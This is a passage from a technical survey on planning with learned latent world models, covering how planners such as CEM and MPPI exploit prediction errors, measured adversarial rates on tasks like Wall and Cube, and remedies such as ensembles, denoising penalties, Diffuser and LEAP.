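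The navigation task TwoRoom seems to be one of the easier cases. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) both examine how far ahead latent models remain useful. Singh rolled out a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom for 75 actions, although the planner looks only 25 actions ahead. The error at the end was 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

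But Singh used recorded actions, and a planner can choose others. Experiments with MuZero by He and colleagues showed that errors can be larger for action sequences the agent rarely takes. Asadi and colleagues' bound avoids this problem only because they assume that $\Delta$ holds for every state and action. Training can't guarantee that, because it only reduces the average error on recorded data.

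A rollout can also leave the training data without any unusual action. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pole whose angle the model receives as a sine and a cosine. Their squares always add up to 1 in the data, but small errors can lead to a prediction of 0.9 and 0.6, which corresponds to no angle. Nothing in training determines what the model should predict next, so its later predictions are close to arbitrary, and the planner keeps the candidates whose predictions happen to be favourable. Psenka and colleagues found that planners with free intermediate states can move to such impossible states directly. A planner that varies only the actions has to reach them through the model's errors.

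### Plans as adversarial examples

Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, so an adversarial example need not be a slightly altered picture. Planning has the same structure, with the actions in place of the image, the goal in place of the class, and the predicted cost in place of the classifier's score. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to reach it when executed.

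Gradients make the similarity closer, because the gradient of the predicted cost is the sum of a true part and an error part:

$$\nabla\hat c=\nabla c+\nabla e.$$

If the two parts are unrelated, the average share of a small step's predicted improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\|\nabla c\|^2}{\|\nabla c\|^2+\|\nabla e\|^2}.$$

This is the earlier formula with slopes in place of spreads. The two formulas can give very different results for the same model. For example, the earlier network predicts $u+0.01\sin(1000u)$ when the real outcome is $u$. If the cost is the outcome itself, the true slope is 1 and the squared slope of the error averages 50, so only 2 percent of the predicted improvement from a small gradient step is real. For a sampling planner whose pushes have a standard deviation of 1, over 99.99 percent of the predicted improvement is real.

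Exploiting the ripple does little damage, though, because its error never exceeds 0.01. Exploitation does serious damage only where the error is large in value, and a gradient planner can reach such an error quickly if the slope leads there.

The number of inputs also matters. Suppose a network's output depends equally strongly on each of $n$ inputs. Shifting every input slightly in its most harmful direction then changes the output about $\sqrt n$ times as much as shifting each one by the same amount in a random direction. This factor is about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 7 for a plan of 50 numbers. If the planner also varies DINO-WM's latent states, which have 75,000 entries each, the factor is about 270 for a single state. This may partly explain why free states are so easy to exploit. A rollout can still magnify small changes to the actions, so a short list of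 actions does not rule out exploitation.

Avoiding gradients does not prevent adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues found them with both CEM and MPPI, which use only predicted costs. Both planners minimise the ordinary planning cost rather than an objective designed to fool the network, and an adversarial plan is one way to make that cost low.

### Vanishing fireballs and a floating humanoid

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give an example from a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained a small policy entirely inside the model, which they called a dream. An evolutionary search adjusted the policy's 1,088 parameters so that the agent would survive as long as possible. Some policies learned a trick that does not exist in the real game. They moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from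 shooting, and their movements could make a fireball disappear if one began to form.

The search was over a policy's parameters, so it isn't planning in the sense used here, but the selection works the same way. Ha and Schmidhuber also varied the model's temperature, which sets how random its predictions are. The table shows the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
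|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived 210 steps in the game, slightly longer than the policies with almost perfect scores in the model. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. This defect affected all policies, so the search did not have to find it. At higher temperatures, a trick that depended on one exact prediction became less reliable, and the policies did better in the real game until the model became too random to learn from. The scores vary widely (the best has a standard deviation of 556), so the exact best temperature is uncertain.

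To test planning, Lutter and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated tasks and compared planning in these models with planning in the simulator. When a humanoid had to stand, the planner found actions that the model predicted would make the body float in mid-air. The models for this task were already poor, and their predictions diverged even for recorded actions.

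In the ball-in-cup task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. The model predicted the collisions between ball and cup correctly when the researchers gave it a fixed series of actions. During planning, the search still found actions that the model predicted would send the ball through the cup. The planner used only one round of 200 candidates per decision, so even a short search can exploit a model's errors. Lutter and colleagues found that tasks with contact between two moving bodies were particularly prone to this exploitation. The planner often overestimated its reward when it used the learned models, but rarely when it used the simulator.

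### Does a low average prediction error protect the planner?

A low average error offers little protection against bad plans, because the planner doesn't choose plans at random. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, training the model to predict longer sequences kept reducing its squared error, but beyond a certain length the reward fell on ball in cup and on a task where a finger spins an object. On ball in cup, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their squared error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The researchers suggest that the ball's exact path after a collision hardly matters for this task, as long as the ball doesn't pass through the cup in the model.

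Tian and colleagues report a similar mismatch for latent models. DINO-WM had a normal validation loss on Wall despite learning two contradictory rates of movement. Recalculating some of LeWM's internal statistics on TwoRoom reduced its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM later lost 10 percent of the problems it had solved, up from 7 percent. That rise is small, but the large improvement in average accuracy didn't stop CEM from exploiting the model's errors.

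A more accurate model can also give worse plans for reasons other than exploitation. Singh compared versions of LeWM on TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away. Three of them, with one-step errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829, reached the goal in 26, 14 and 80 percent of trials respectively, so the least accurate did best. In the most accurate one, the latent distance to the goal stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore lower the cost even when the model predicted the movement correctly. Replacing the latent distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised the success rate from 26 to 98 percent without retraining the model. The comparison covers one simple environment and one training run per model, and the models differed in several other ways.

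Alrasheed and colleagues found a related problem on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. When the planner used the real simulator instead of the learned model, but still planned only five steps ahead, success fell from 92 to 41 percent as the target moved from five to 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40 percent at the longer distance, so prediction error can explain very little of the failure. Making the predictor up to 81 times larger improved its validation loss but not the distance over which it reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones.

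Better prediction does help if the model also becomes more accurate on the plans that the search selects. Lutter and colleagues saw reward rise as squared error fell while they trained a single model, and planning in the exact simulator removed most of the overestimation. But a test on recorded actions can't measure the error on selected plans, so researchers have to execute those plans and compare their true costs with the predicted costs.

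## How often do plans exploit errors in current world models?

Most benchmarks report how often an agent reaches its goal with replanning, which doesn't show how good any single plan was. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and executed the current plan after every round, each time from the same starting state. They used released models and the usual CEM settings, with each search running for 30 rounds and returning the mean of the Gaussian as the plan.

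On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search ran for 60. After round 11, the predicted cost kept falling but the true cost rose. Over the same stretch, the share of a predicted advantage that was real fell from 85 to 44 percent.

LeWM showed a much weaker version of this pattern. On Cube, success peaked at 0.68 and ended at 0.64, and on TwoRoom it fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search across the three tasks, so one could not tell from it that the plans had stopped improving.

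On Wall, extra rounds seem to do more harm than extra candidates. Tripling the candidates per round changed the success rate after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.45, which is not a significant difference. This is consistent with an error that grows steadily in one direction, because each refit can move the samples further in that direction.

### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues summarise these failures in one number:

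$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}}.$$

On Wall, CEM had a working plan after at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems. The final plan failed on 64 of those, so the adversarial rate is 52 percent. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations tested. JEPA-WM is a world model that Terver and colleagues released.

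| Task | World model and planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM with MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM with CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM with CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM with MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM with CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
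| PushT | LeWM with CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM with CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM with CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM with CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

With DINO-WM and CEM, the rate at which plans exploit model errors ranges from 0 to 52 percent across tasks. MPPI did worse than CEM on Wall with both models, but the two planners were almost equal on Cube and TwoRoom. Each zero comes from only about 50 problems, so the underlying rate could be as high as 6 percent.

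The adversarial rate is higher than the net loss from searching too long, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans reached the goal, even one that only just reached it and missed a round later. On Wall, the best single round solved about 83 problems and the last round solved 58, a fall of 30 percent. On Cube, the fall was about 7 percent, less than half the adversarial rate. Some of the switching between success and failure may be ordinary fluctuation, although this caused no losses on PushT or PointMaze with DINO-WM.

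The rate leaves out problems that no round solved, so a planner can have a low rate and still perform poorly. With JEPA-WM on PushT, CEM's final plans failed on only 6 percent of the problems it had solved in some round, but they succeeded on 67 percent of all problems.

The researchers also found that the later failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one in every case they could compare, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. This confirms that the model ranked the two plans wrongly. But it does little to explain why the later plan failed, because predicted cost falls during the search whether or not the plans are getting worse.

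### Can the model's output reveal a bad plan?

If failing plans looked unusual, an agent could reject them before acting. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan scores as more suspicious than a random successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

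| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these scores is reliable enough to screen plans. Those in the first three rows use only the model's prediction, and the search has already selected plans whose predictions end near the goal. All but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95 percent of those on Cube, had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

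The actions themselves are slightly more informative on Wall, where failing plans often contain actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting every sampled action to the training range lowered the adversarial rate only from 52 to 37 percent on Wall and left it at 16 percent on Cube. Only 3 percent of the actions on Cube had been out of range, so most of the adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

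### The labelling error behind the Wall result

On Wall, DINO-WM underestimates how far each action moves the agent, because the stored positions in its training data don't match the images. Tian and colleagues tested whether this caused the failures by fine-tuning the model on corrected positions and running CEM again.

| Version of DINO-WM | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
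| Released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Positions corrected from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

The extra training can't explain this improvement, because in a separate test on 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 0.42 with the original positions and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

The study's most dramatic result therefore comes mainly from a mistake in one dataset. With corrected positions, CEM loses at most 5 percent of the problems it solves with DINO-WM on any of the three tasks. It would be wrong to treat 52 percent as typical of latent world models, or even of DINO-WM.

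The mistake doesn't account for every high rate. LeWM lost 47 percent of its solved problems on Reacher and 16 or 17 percent on Cube, and the researchers did not identify a specific cause for those failures. They also didn't repeat the correction for JEPA-WM, so its losses on Wall could have the same cause as DINO-WM's.

The Wall case is still relevant to other datasets because anyone recording robot data can mislabel a position or a unit, and the validation loss can look normal despite the mistake.

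### How replanning hides the failures

With replanning, CEM solved 88 percent of the Wall problems using the same uncorrected model, partly because the released Wall procedure stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. The first plans solved 54 percent of the problems. The rest of the increase came from a second plan, which started where the first had left the agent.

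Replanning can also offset the effect of a longer search. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, CEM ran all 30 rounds but the agent could make ten plans, and it succeeded in 82 percent of Wall trials. The 39 percent for a single plan came from a different set of problems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

Wall suits replanning because the model predicts the direction of a movement correctly and gets only its size wrong. Each new observation removes most of the accumulated error, as in the toy problem where the system moves twice as far as predicted. On Cube, a second plan raised success only from 0.64 to 0.70. One of the failing plans dropped the cube far from its target, which is harder to correct than stopping in the wrong place.

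### Is CEM robust to model error?

Researchers often choose CEM because they expect it to cope with an imperfect model. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), for example, says it uses CEM because the method is robust to compounding errors, and describes gradient planners as sensitive to model inaccuracies.

The best direct evidence for this view comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who measured what they call the model-simulator gap:

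$$\Delta=\text{true cost}-\text{predicted cost}.$$

A large positive gap between true and predicted cost means the plan is worse than the model predicts. On 50 PointMaze problems that were not in DINO-WM's training data, planning with gradient descent lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap grew. Planning with CEM lowered both costs, and there was practically no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Gradient descent may move the plan smoothly into states unlike the training data, or it may get stuck in local minima where the model is wrong. Their later experiments support the second explanation, because adversarial fine-tuning reduced the gap but fine-tuning on the planner's own trajectories did not.

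Tian and colleagues' results agree with the PointMaze finding. On the same task with the same model, CEM solved all 50 problems and lost none by the end of the search. It was less reliable on Wall and Reacher. Small, steep errors mislead gradient planners more than CEM, but an error that changes the ranking of plans over a wide range of actions, such as the one the mislabelled Wall data produced, also affects CEM.

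CEM's advantage over gradient descent also varied by task in Agrawal and colleagues' tests with replanning. On PointMaze, CEM succeeded in 92 percent of trials and gradient descent in 68 percent. The rates were 92 and 76 percent on PushT, 66 and 42 percent on Reacher, and 82 and 80 percent on Wall. CEM therefore had almost no advantage on Wall, where DINO-WM's error is known to be large, though with 50 trials per task this may be a coincidence.

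These studies support the claim that CEM avoids some model errors that trap gradient descent, at least on PointMaze. They don't show that CEM is robust in general, or which planner exploits errors more often on other tasks, because Agrawal and colleagues plotted the gap only for PointMaze and Tian and colleagues did not measure an adversarial rate for gradient descent.

### Did the search miss a good plan, or did the model rank it too low?

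A plan can fail without exploiting a model error if the search misses a better plan that the model would have ranked first. *Search or Scoring?* checks for this by having the model score an action sequence known to reach the goal. If the model predicts a lower cost for that sequence than for every recorded CEM candidate, the failure is a search error. Otherwise it is a ranking error, because the model rated at least one candidate as good as or better than a plan that works.

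On PushT, most failures were search errors. The known solution had a lower predicted cost than CEM's plan in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. In another test on PushT, the researchers executed 900 of CEM's candidates for each problem. Choosing the candidate with the best real outcome would have rescued only three of 20 failures, because none of the executed candidates worked in the other 17. This is consistent with DINO-WM's adversarial rate of zero on PushT.

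The simulated robot-arm tasks in Metaworld gave the opposite result. With either model, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates. The cost function worked well when computed from the images that the simulator actually reached, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC fell to 0.54 when computed from the model's predictions of those images. Failures in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, were also mostly ranking errors.

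Whether more computation is worthwhile depends on the type of failure. Quadrupling the search lowered the true cost only in the settings where search errors dominated, and the improvement was clear only for DINO-WM. The type of failure can also change within a task. With PushT goals twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures were ranking errors.

Different comparisons may explain why *Search or Scoring?* counted 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search errors, while Tian and colleagues found high adversarial rates there. Tian and colleagues compare a failing plan with an earlier plan from the same search, which may only just have reached the goal. *Search or Scoring?* compares it with a scripted route through the door. The model can wrongly prefer the failing plan to the earlier one and still give the scripted route a lower cost than both. Tian and colleagues would then count the failure as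 exploitation, and *Search or Scoring?* would count it as a search error.

#### How a ranking error becomes a search error

CEM can turn a model error into a search error. If the model underestimates the cost of a group of similar plans, those plans enter the elite set and the next samples cluster around them. CEM is then less likely to sample good plans, even if the model would rank them correctly.

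In the walker and cheetah experiment by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, correcting only the first such ranking lowered the true cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of task and training run.

The researchers fixed the procedure and the measure of success before looking at the last six combinations. If the correction made no difference, the chance of all six results going in the same direction as the earlier ones would be one in 64. In several of these combinations, the corrected search was behind the ordinary one after the next round and ahead only at the end.

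The size of the effect may not carry over to better models, because a correct ranking adds a great deal of information to a model as weak as this one. In a related audit of four such models, including the one in this experiment, the average share of candidate pairs ranked in the right order stayed close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and in the last round it was 50.3 percent for the walker and 52.3 percent for the cheetah. The researchers also chose this model from the four partly because of how it ranked the candidates from its own search, but they did so before seeing any results of the correction.

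### How far ahead can current models plan?

Plans towards distant goals often fail because the world model stops ranking good actions reliably, which has little to do with exploitation. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a goal can be before this happens. They compared the expert's next actions with 100 random action sequences at points along successful demonstrations in Meta-World. The *plannable range* is the largest tested distance to the target at which, on average, at most 10 percent of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

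In tests of world models built on five image and video encoders, the plannable range was between five and ten steps when the models predicted five control steps ahead. The experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. In recordings from real WidowX robot arms, the range was between zero and five recorded steps, though the robots and time steps differ too much for a direct comparison.

Most of this limit comes from stopping the rollout too early. On four tasks with doors and drawers, with the target 20 steps away, about 33 percent of random action sequences scored better than the expert's when the rollout was five steps long. On one of those tasks, closing a drawer, 75 percent did. When the rollout was 20 steps long, no random sequence beat the expert's on any of the four tasks.

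Perfectly ranking the expert's actions against random ones is an easy test, because most random sequences do nothing useful. When the alternatives were altered versions of the expert's actions, the best encoder still met the 10 percent threshold at 30 steps for moderate changes, but not for smaller ones. Planning is an even harder test, because the planner searches for the sequences that the model overrates most.

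Longer rollouts also improved control. The table gives success rates on 16 tasks using CEM and V-JEPA 2.1, one of the five encoders. The goal for each task was an image of the completed task.

| Rollout | Without new observations | Replanning after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The longer rollouts took six times as much computation. Replanning with a 30-step rollout still reached 47 percent when it used fewer candidates to keep total computation the same. With a short rollout, replanning added only seven percentage points, because a new observation corrects the agent's estimate of its current state but the goal is still beyond the last predicted step.

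Giving the short-range planner intermediate goals five steps ahead raised its success from 30 to 76 percent. These goals came from an expert solving the same episode, whereas an agent would normally have to find them itself. The result therefore shows what the model can do when it is given good intermediate goals.

Model error is easier to see once rollouts are long enough. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, planning in the simulator succeeded in 4 percent of trials with five-step rollouts and 55 percent with 20-step rollouts. Planning in the learned model with the same search and 20-step rollouts succeeded in 37 percent. Some of that 18-point gap probably comes from prediction errors, but the simulator's planner also calculated distance using the true positions of the hand and objects, which may have given it a better cost to minimise.

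## Can the planner be kept where the model is accurate?

Some remedies for model exploitation leave the world model as it is and steer the planner away from plans on which the model may be wrong. Most of them add a penalty to the predicted cost:

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,\mu(a).$$

Here $\mu(a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the plan $a$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this estimate counts. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods in nearly this form, but with $\mu$ squared.

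A perfect penalty would give a useful guarantee. Suppose the model's error on a plan is never larger than $\mu(a)$, and $\lambda$ is 1. The true cost of any plan is then at most its penalised cost. If $a^\star$ has the lowest penalised cost and $b$ is any other candidate,

$$c(a^\star)\le\tilde c(a^\star)\le\tilde c(b)\le c(b)+2\mu(b).$$

The chosen plan is therefore at most $2\mu(b)$ worse than $b$, so with the penalty it is enough to have one good plan with a small $\mu$. The similar bound in the section on model exploitation, which had no penalty, required a small error on every candidate because the search might pick any of them.

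Nobody knows how to compute such a $\mu$ for a large neural network. The methods below use substitutes, such as the disagreement between several models or the distance from the training data, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the substitute.

### Clipping actions and stopping early

Two simple remedies need no penalty. Clipping limits every sampled action to the range in the training data, and early stopping ends the search before the plans get worse. Tian and colleagues compared both with the more elaborate remedies described below. The table gives the success rate of CEM's plan without replanning, on Wall with DINO-WM and on Cube and TwoRoom with LeWM.

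| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Clipping | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Penalty on disagreement between models | 0.61 | – | – |
| Consistency check on single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Round-trip check on sums of actions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 percent, but it also lowered success because it excluded working plans along with false ones. The ordinary search had a working plan at the end of at least one round for 165 of the 200 problems, while the figures for the clipped search imply about 141.

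The predicted cost doesn't indicate when to stop, so Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round using about 50 separate problems. Choosing the round with hindsight on the test problems gave the same success rates on Wall and Cube, and a success rate of 0.80 on TwoRoom. Stopping early can return only a plan that the ordinary search passes through, so it doesn't help when that search is already heading in the wrong direction.

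### Disagreement between several models

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually make similar predictions where the data are plentiful and different ones where they have to extrapolate. Disagreement within a set of such networks, called an ensemble, can therefore indicate where a single model is unreliable.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a planner called PETS on this idea. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state. PETS draws many possible next states, called particles, and feeds each one back into the models with the next action, up to the planning horizon, as *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains. It scores the action sequence by the average reward over all particles.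 On a simulated running cheetah, Soft Actor Critic needed 8 times as much experience as PETS and Proximal Policy Optimization needed 125 times as much. Both of those methods learn a policy without a world model.

Averaging the predictions of several models helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If true costs and a single model's errors have the same spread, half of any predicted advantage is real. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share rises only to 54 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 56 percent.

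Averaging the predictions of several models can also hide disagreement between them, which is a sign of possible model error. Suppose four models predict a cost of 10 for a plan and the fifth predicts 0. The average is 8, so the planner chooses this plan over one for which all five predict 8.5. If the planner adds the standard deviation of the predictions, which is 4 for the first plan and 0 for the second, the totals are 12 and 8.5, and it chooses the second plan.

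MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, apply this kind of caution when an agent has to learn from recorded data alone. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* describes MOPO as penalising uncertain rollouts and MOReL as building a pessimistic model. Both use the model to train a policy rather than to search for a new plan at each decision.

MOReL and MOPO get very different results. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) collects scores on nine datasets of simulated running and walking robots, where 100 corresponds to an expert. MOReL averaged 72.9 and MOPO 42.1, while imitating the recorded actions gave 51.9. On one dataset, however, MOPO scored higher than all eight other methods. Because the scores come from several studies, we can't tell from them whether the penalty itself caused the gap.

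#### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. In the toy system that moves by $2u$ when the model predicts $u$, five copies of the model all predict that a push of 3 reaches the goal, so their disagreement is zero even though the true cost is 9.

The Wall task comes close to this case because every model trained on its data learns from the same wrong positions. Tian and colleagues retrained DINO-WM's predictor four times and penalised disagreement among the four new versions and the original. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, more than one might expect when the models share an error, possibly because the false plans often contain actions larger than any in the data, and the models extrapolate differently for such actions. Correcting the positions raised success to 0.82, so the ensemble recovered about half of the success lost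 to the error.

A gradient planner that reduces disagreement between models can also settle at a point far from the data where their predictions happen to cross. The disagreement is zero at such a point even if both models are wrong. Suh and colleagues saw signs of this when planning 60 steps for a cart that has to swing up a pole. With a penalty on ensemble disagreement, CEM eventually found better plans than the gradient optimiser Adam. They attribute this to local minima in the disagreement.

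### Staying close to the recorded data

A planner can also use how unusual a plan looks, compared with past experience, as a proxy for the model's error. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, demonstrated both the problem and this remedy on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor turns substances A and C into a liquid product, D. Three valves control two feeds and an outlet, and the plant shuts down if the pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour.

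The researchers trained a recurrent network on about half a million simulated steps, in which conventional controllers ran the plant with randomly chosen targets. They then used 10,000 rounds of Adam to optimise a plan for the next 30 hours, which consisted of 900 numbers, one for each of three valves at each of 300 time steps. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The model predicted a good outcome, but in the simulator the plant departed from the prediction and exceeded the pressure limit. The optimiser had exploited the model's errors even though the dataset was large and there were only three controls.

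The remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a network $g$ that learns to remove noise. Boney and colleagues cut the recorded trajectories into short windows $x$ of measurements and valve settings, added random noise, and trained $g$ to recover the originals. The planner then adds

$$\alpha\sum_t\|g(x_t)-x_t\|^2$$

to its cost. A familiar window passes through $g$ almost unchanged. An unfamiliar one changes a lot, because $g$ moves it towards the data. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser is

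$$g(x)=x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. For example, if the data follow a standard normal distribution and $\sigma=0.5$, the best denoiser is $g(x)=0.8x$. The penalty, leaving out $\alpha$, is 0.04 at $x=1$ and 1 at $x=5$.

With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers. The model's predictions also stayed close to what happened. This was only one task in one simulator, but the test was demanding because the plan ran for all 30 hours without replanning.

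A second experiment used PETS ensembles trained on 300 episodes with the running cheetah. Without the penalty, planning with Adam failed completely, so averaging over an ensemble did not protect a gradient planner. With the penalty, Adam averaged a return of 12,796. CEM scored 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. On a cart with a pole, where neither planner exploited the model, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

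The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning for each task. Boney and colleagues used 0.001 for the cart and up to 2 for the cheetah.

#### Distance to the data and its gradient

Suh and colleagues start from the distance between a planned state-action pair $x$ and the recorded pairs $x_i$. They smooth it so that it has a usable gradient everywhere:

$$d_\sigma(x)^2=-\sigma^2\log\sum_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+C.$$

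The constant $C$ keeps the result positive. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the expression approaches half the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair, apart from the constant. They prove that gradient descent on this distance ends at a recorded pair if $\sigma$ gradually falls to zero. Ensemble disagreement doesn't guarantee this.

Comparing every planned step with the whole dataset would be slow. But the smoothed distance equals $-\sigma^2\log p_\sigma(x)$ up to a constant, where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the data after adding noise. A network can learn the gradient of $\log p_\sigma$, known as the score, by predicting the noise added to a recorded pair. This is score matching, which is also used in diffusion models that generate images. The planner adds the learned gradient to the gradient of the reward, without computing the distance. In the cart-pole test, the score-guided plan stayed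 inside the region of the training data, while an ordinary plan left it. CEM converged much more slowly than the gradient planners.

Distance to the data bounds the model's error only if that error can't change too quickly. If it can grow by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error at $x$ is at most the error at the nearest recorded pair plus $L$ times the distance to that pair. With an error of 0.01 at the recorded pair, $L=2$ and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.21. Researchers have to estimate $L$ from the data, and on Wall the error at the recorded pair is already large.

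### Generating plausible plans

A planner can also build familiarity into the way it produces plans. Janner and colleagues' Diffuser is a diffusion model trained on whole trajectories of states and actions. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each round until a plausible trajectory remains. In every round, a second network that predicts the total reward $J$ shifts the result slightly towards higher reward:

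$$\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(m+\alpha\Sigma\nabla J(m),\,\Sigma\big).$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the plan with $i$ rounds of denoising left, $m$ is the denoiser's proposal for the next version, $\Sigma$ sets the remaining noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward. Diffuser fixes the first state to the current one. It can also fix the last state to a goal and fill in the rest, as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.

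Janner and colleagues tested this on mazes where reaching the goal can take hundreds of steps. Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, on a scale where an expert scores 100. MPPI scored between 5 and 33 even though it planned with the true dynamics, so Diffuser did better because it found long routes, not because it avoided model error. On the nine robot datasets, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as the best methods that train a policy without a world model.

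When MPPI searched freely over actions and used Diffuser only to predict their outcomes, the agent did no better than random, even though the same network produced good plans when it generated them itself. This result supports restricting which plans the search can produce.

Diffuser needs many passes through its network to generate a plan. Starting from the previous plan let it use a tenth of the rounds with only a modest loss in performance. The reward network is also learned, so a large $\alpha$ could push plans towards its errors.

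*LeFlow* (2026) applies a similar idea to latent world models. It generates a path of latent states, and a second network infers each action from the states immediately before and after it.

### LEAP: a learned first guess and a second opinion on the goal

LEAP, the planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, combines several of these precautions with LeWM. A network trained on recorded expert actions produces the first plan. L-BFGS, a gradient method that estimates curvature from earlier steps, then refines the plan for ten iterations. LEAP clips the result to the allowed actions. Its cost is the latent distance plus a term, with a weight of 10, that compares a decoder's description of the last two predicted states with a description of the goal.

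In 100 trials on each of four tasks, LEAP averaged 94.8 percent success and CEM 77.5, with almost the same planning time. The gap was largest on Cube, where LEAP solved every trial and CEM solved 62 percent. On PushT, LEAP solved 90 percent and CEM 88.

Most of this gain comes from parts of LEAP other than the extra cost term. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, CEM reached 77.0 percent, LEAP without the extra cost term reached 91.0 percent, and full LEAP reached 96.5 percent. The first 14 points therefore come from the learned first guess, the gradient search and the clipping, but the test did not measure how much each contributed.

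The extra term can penalise a predicted state that resembles the goal in latent space but differs from it physically, but it can't detect a wrong prediction, because the decoder uses the same predicted state as the first term. If the model wrongly predicts that the cube will reach its target, both terms are small. The paper accordingly doesn't claim that a low cost guarantees closeness to the training data. The extra term also needs a numerical description of the goal, which a goal image doesn't supply.

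Average success fell from 96.5 to 91.0 percent when the number of optimisation iterations was raised from ten to 20, and success on Reacher fell from 92 to 78 percent. Success on Reacher also varied irregularly with the weight of the extra term. It was 86 percent with a weight of 0, 68 percent with a weight of 1 or 3, and 92 percent with a weight of 10.

### Staying close to a policy

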